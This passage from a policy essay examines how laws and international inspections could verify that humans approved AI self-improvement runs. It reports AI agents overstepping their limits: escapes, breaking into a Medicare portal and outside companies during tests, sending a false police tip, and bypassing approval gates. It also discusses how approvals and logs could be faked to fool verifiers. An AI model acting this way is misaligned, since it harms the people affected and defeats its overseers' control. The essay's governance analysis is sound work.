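No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and state laws cover leaks of personal data. An unapproved training run would usually involve neither. If a company falsely advertised that people approved every step, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deception, but only after someone had discovered that the claim was false.

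California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027, under essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of the escapes by AI agents so far had clearly met that definition.

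California's definition includes unauthorized changes to a model's weights, but only if they result in death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Neither provision would require a manager to report letting an agent's run start without a signature.

The duty to follow a published framework could matter more. If a developer's framework promised human approval for every self-improvement step, skipping an approval would break California law even if nobody was hurt. But developers write their own frameworks. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune. The law also doesn't require developers to report their own breaches.

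Federal guidance from October 2026 is broader but voluntary. It defines a *control incident* as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits on its task or measures that preserve human oversight. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition would cover an agent that bypassed an approval gate, unless a manager had told it to go ahead without approval, because the agent would then have been following instructions.

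The guidance also asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and provides a way to report near misses. A White House task force has said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act required a report at all, since its definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. A skipped approval with no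 further consequences would almost certainly fall outside the definition.

Britain has no dedicated AI law and no general duty to report AI incidents. Companies must usually tell the data protection regulator about a risky leak of personal data within 72 hours, but this duty doesn't cover an unapproved run that leaks no personal data.

When no law requires disclosure, companies decide when to disclose a failure. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologized for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked.

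In September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure under which any employee can flag a suspected incident. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. The earliest of the six newly disclosed incidents dated from the previous October.

If a deadline starts on discovery, a developer that rarely checks its records could also meet it every time. In July, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 15-day deadline that started on discovery would not have counted the first two months. For approvals, a regulator could start the deadline when the run begins, because the developer should already know by then whether anyone has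 approved the run.

Stricter duties could also make reports less candid. Hoefer points out that a detailed report is useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors who want to find out what a company knew and when. A regulator might get fuller reports by promising lower penalties for failures that a company reports promptly.

### Would the law protect an employee who reported it?

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of SB 53. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a suspected breach of a statute to the authorities or to their superiors. Both laws would help an employee who reported that the company had skipped an approval required by its published framework. If only an internal policy required the approval,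 the employee would probably have to show that skipping it created a serious danger.

Large developers must also let safety staff report concerns anonymously through an internal channel, and must pass the reports to their officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. That exception matters when the person who skipped the approval runs the company. Under OpenAI's voluntary procedure, an employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership, which would be little help then.

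Federal law gives employees some protection if they report fraud on investors, which might cover reports that a company lied to shareholders about its approvals. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect people who report AI security flaws and violations more generally.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and the AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of the Act. Whistleblowers can go to the authorities without first telling the company. But the Act doesn't require approval for self-improvement steps, so reporting a skipped approval would be covered only if skipping it also breached some other duty.

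In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety, among other things, if they reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. An engineer who reported a missing approval signature would be protected only if it fit one of the Act's categories. None of these whistleblowing rules offers a reward like the one Ranbaxy's whistleblower received.

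Making approval a legal duty would do much to solve this problem in all three places, because an employee could report a missing approval as a breach of the law without having to prove that the run was dangerous.

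## What changes when the verifier is a foreign state?

A foreign state has no legal powers over the AI developer, and it has to allow for the possibility that the developer's own government ordered the self-improvement run. If so, an employee who reports a missing approval to that government will get little help.

A government could deceive a rival by forging approvals or, more easily, by ordering the developer's managers to sign everything. Under such an order the records would be flawless, because authorized people would have signed for the right files before each run. These approvals would be nominal, but they might satisfy the literal wording of the red line, since the minister who gave the order is human. A government would need to forge approvals mainly for runs that it learned about too late or wanted to hide.

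### The five claims when the government may be lying

| Claim | What a dishonest government could do | What a foreign state could still confirm |
|---|---|---|
| An authorized person approved | Authorize anyone, or have one office sign with everyone's keys | A key from a list exchanged in advance signed the approval |
| Approval came first | Have managers sign everything in advance | The approval existed before the run |
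| Approval covered this change | Show one file and run another | A declared run used the approved file, if chips that both sides trust rerun part of it |
| Every change had approval | Hide a data centre and falsify power bills and customs records | Probably that no large unapproved run took place at the declared sites |
| The approver examined the change | Order her to sign and coach her for questions | Very little |

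The order of events is the easiest thing for a foreign state to confirm. Once it holds a copy of the chain of hashes, nobody can insert an approval into that chain, even with the help of officials in the developer's country. The state could also issue the timestamp from which the developer derives a run's random seed, so it wouldn't have to trust the other country's timestamping service.

Completeness suffers most, because a government can falsify the invoices and electricity bills that a regulator would compare with a developer's account. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It says detection is uncertain at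 about 1,000 chips and likely to be difficult below 100. Useful research can need far fewer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two well-known models took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide.

Planted flaws can test whether approvers read what they sign, but only if a few engineers keep the flaws secret. If their own government was cheating, those engineers would be under pressure to warn the approvers. A log also wouldn't show that a minister had telephoned the approvers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level is meant to detect active deception. The framework's designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

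### What arms inspectors can ask for

Arms-control treaties often begin with declarations in which each state lists what it has, so inspectors can treat an undeclared item as a breach even if it has harmed nobody. For an approval rule, states could declare their developers, models and approvers, and give one another hashes of the decision logs.

In routine inspections, inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors can examine a warhead directly, but they can check a past decision only through its records. If they examined 300 approvals on each of 18 visits, they would see 5,400 of the 3.65 million that the developer in the earlier example makes each year. They would almost certainly notice if a tenth of all approvals were false, but if only one were false, they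 would have less than a 0.2% chance of finding it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows *challenge inspections*. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no state has ever used this right. Short notice would work less well for records than for weapons. A day is hardly enough to empty a large data centre, but an AI system could write a year's worth of false review notes in that time. Hashes lodged abroad would expose the false notes, but only if the developer had lodged them long before anyone suspected it.

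Inspectors under the convention may interview a site's staff. Inspectors checking approvals could likewise pick fifteen at random on arrival and ask each approver separately what the change did and what had worried her about it. If one approval in five rested on no examination, a sample of fifteen would include at least one such approval 96% of the time. A government could hardly coach people about thousands of changes. But honest approvers forget details, and frightened ones may repeat what they were told to say. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct, which would put the suspected government in the room. Lie detectors wouldn't solve these problems, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

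Inspected states also have secrets unrelated to the treaty, and *managed access* lets them hide those. In a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers, though it must then try to demonstrate compliance some other way. This suits a search for nerve gas, because inspectors can test the contents of a tank without reading a document. But the evidence for an approval is mostly documents, so the same measures would hide it. Inspectors checking approvals would need something more like the sealed rooms proposed for chip monitoring.

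Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could be stationed outside certain plants for thirteen years. They could weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the plants. Inspectors using a network tap at a data centre could similarly examine the traffic that leaves, but not the computing inside.

States also rely on their own intelligence. Arms treaties use the term *national technical means* for satellites, intercepted signals and other remote observation, and several forbid states to interfere with them. Satellite images may reveal a data centre but can't show a decision being made. An intercepted order for managers to sign everything by Friday, or testimony from an approver who had fled abroad, would be better evidence of nominal approval than most inspections could provide. Scher and colleagues propose offering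 asylum to such witnesses and their families. However, a government that publishes an intercept reveals how it listens, and the accused state can call the message a fake.

### Seals, cameras and a decision made in an office

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, can't keep an inspector beside every container. It relies on *continuity of knowledge*, meaning that once inspectors have established what a container holds, they keep watch over it so that they don't have to measure it again. In simplified form:

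1. The state declares what is in the container.
2. An inspector measures the contents and compares them with the declaration.
3. The inspector closes the container with a numbered seal that nobody should be able to open without leaving traces. A camera may watch the area as well.
4. Months later, an inspector examines the seal and the recordings. If both are intact, the old measurement still counts.
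5. If someone has broken the seal or the camera has failed, the inspector may have to measure the contents again.

The IAEA uses more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. These tools let it monitor more than 700 declared facilities.

A hash shows whether a file has changed, much as a seal shows whether a container has been opened, and anyone with the file can recompute the hash. A manager's decision happens only once, so an outsider has to observe it at the time. If no outsider watched the manager examine the reward function on Tuesday, there is no observation for a seal to preserve, and if the camera failed that morning, nobody can repeat the observation. She could read the file again, but that would be a new review, done after the run had begun.

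The nearest equivalent would be a room where approvers had to work. Both states would inspect a computer there, close it with their own seals, and install a signing key that works only on that machine. The computer would display the file, record its hash and accept a signature while a camera filmed whoever was sitting at it. The footage would stay encrypted unless both states agreed to open it. Such a room could stop a program from signing in the manager's place and could show that she had the file in front of her for 50 minutes, but not that she understood it or that her superiors would have let her refuse.

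Alternatively, the verifier could have someone present when the decision is made. American meat plants, similarly, can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site.

### What the published proposals would check

Of three published plans for verification between states, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides a way to verify an approval, which foreign inspectors would give themselves. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer's government would have to submit all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes.

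If a foreign state's own inspector signed the approval, the state would need no further proof that the approval was genuine and came before the run. It would still need monitoring to confirm that the approved code was the code that ran. Inspectors might also sign without looking closely, for example if two governments in a hurry traded approvals for each other's runs.

The treaty doesn't require a check on whether anyone at the developer approved a training run. It also requires no approval for runs below 10^22 operations, which 16 H100 chips would take about a week to reach. If an agent changed its own tools, there would be no training run for the inspectors to approve. Larger improvements might be illegal altogether, because the treaty would let an international body ban research that significantly advances general-purpose AI.

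Under the treaty's challenge inspections, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the treaty's executive council agreed by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so the consensus rule, read literally, would let either block an inspection of its own sites.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods of detecting unauthorized data centres and unauthorized training. Wasil and colleagues count a run without a licence as unauthorized, which comes close to an approval rule. Inspectors could audit training transcripts, interview staff, and read chips' activity logs to check that only licensed code had run. But none of the ten methods tests whether the official who issued the licence had examined the run. They list "doctoring logs" among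 the ways to evade inspection, and leave detecting AI systems that do forbidden AI research to future work.

The United Nations brief, by independent scientists on the Secretary-General's advisory board, also focuses on computing. It lists computing capacity, location, training data and whether AI systems follow "declared protocols" among the things states could verify. A state could declare an approval procedure as one of these protocols, but the brief doesn't mention checking for one. Under the scheme it describes, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that supply computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. Developers wouldn't need permission, though the scientists think a licensing system could follow.

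They also report that experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to build verification into chips in a form that rival states could use. The most optimistic expert estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

Researchers from China and the West are now working on this problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how to turn broad goals into claims that states can check, and distinguishes verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. An approval rule would probably need all three, with people observing decisions, hashes making later changes to the records detectable, and monitored chips revealing missing records.

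### Is a halt easier to verify?

Scher and colleagues want to halt the development of more capable AI because they think nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. A halt, like any ban, also has an advantage for verification because the verifier wouldn't need to check whether a human had approved a run. Under an approval rule, two physically identical runs can differ in legality because only one was approved.

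Numerical limits also leave less room for argument about wording. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so neither had to judge whether the other had thought carefully enough before a test.

This advantage applies mainly to large runs, and it shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, so a fixed limit would permit increasingly capable models. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research. But checking that nobody is working on better algorithms is probably at least as hard as checking approvals. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI system than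 to verify that existing ones aren't doing dangerous research.

The best argument for an approval rule is that governments have their own reasons to want one. Whatever they think of their rivals, few would want a company's AI to rewrite itself without anyone's knowledge. The rule would also let them keep developing AI, unlike the halt in the draft treaty. The treaty's drafters concede that a halt would forgo useful capabilities, give up America's lead and impose costs on industry, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. By contrast, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI self-improvement as already a red line for many decision makers.

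Presidents Trump and Xi accepted a similar principle for weapons when they agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In November 2024, the two countries had already reached an agreement covering AI in nuclear command and control, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

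Neither president has explained how the Shenzhen pledge will work, and that may be part of its appeal, because a promise that nobody can check is easy to make. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact doesn't require trust, but that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. An approval rule would provide little of that confidence about a government that can order its managers to sign. It could provide more about that government's companies and their AI agents, which the government also has reason to control.

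Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic about rules on process. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop AI. On the evidence so far, states would probably sign an approval rule more readily than a halt, but could verify a halt more easily, at least for large runs. They could also combine the two, as in the draft treaty, with a ban above one threshold and joint approval below it.

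Slowing development is another possibility. It would leave more time for inspection, though verifying a speed limit would raise its own measurement problems. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

### Spies, unequal access and false accusations

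An inspector who checks approvals learns more than one who counts chips. A decision log shows what a developer is trying, what worked and what its managers refused, and a rival could save months by avoiding the same failures. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, but they could remember what they had read. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to protect. The idea behind a 400-line reward function might fit in one sentence. American and Chinese officials would be discussing such access amid the accusations of AI theft reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

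Access would also be unequal. The draft treaty would give the United States and China everything its technical body collected but would not guarantee other states the same, so Britain or India might have to take the two powers' word that both were complying. Military and intelligence data centres could have fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring. Fewer visits to such sites would be understandable, but a government might well choose one for a secret project. Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different sites could seem unfair.

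Even with equal treaty rights, the two countries would start from different positions. Every company failure in the previous section involved an American developer, and a Chinese verifier can read about all of them without inspecting anything. If American verifiers can read less about Chinese developers, they will want more inspections, and China may regard that demand as one-sided.

False accusations could be more dangerous than missed violations. Suppose 5% of inspected states are cheating, and an inspection catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of honest states. Out of 1,000 inspections, 45 would catch a cheating state and 95 would flag an honest one, so about two-thirds of accusations would be false. If inspectors accused only states that also failed a second, independent inspection with the same error rates, about four-fifths of accusations would be correct, but inspectors would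 miss 19% of cheating states instead of 10%.

Under the draft treaty, the response to a violation could range from extra monitoring to sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. The treaty would also presume that unauthorized development in breach of its training limits was aimed at superintelligence. A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for clarification. Five days may be enough to find a misplaced signature, but a developer that lost a day's log entries while moving its storage might never be able to prove that the approvals had existed.
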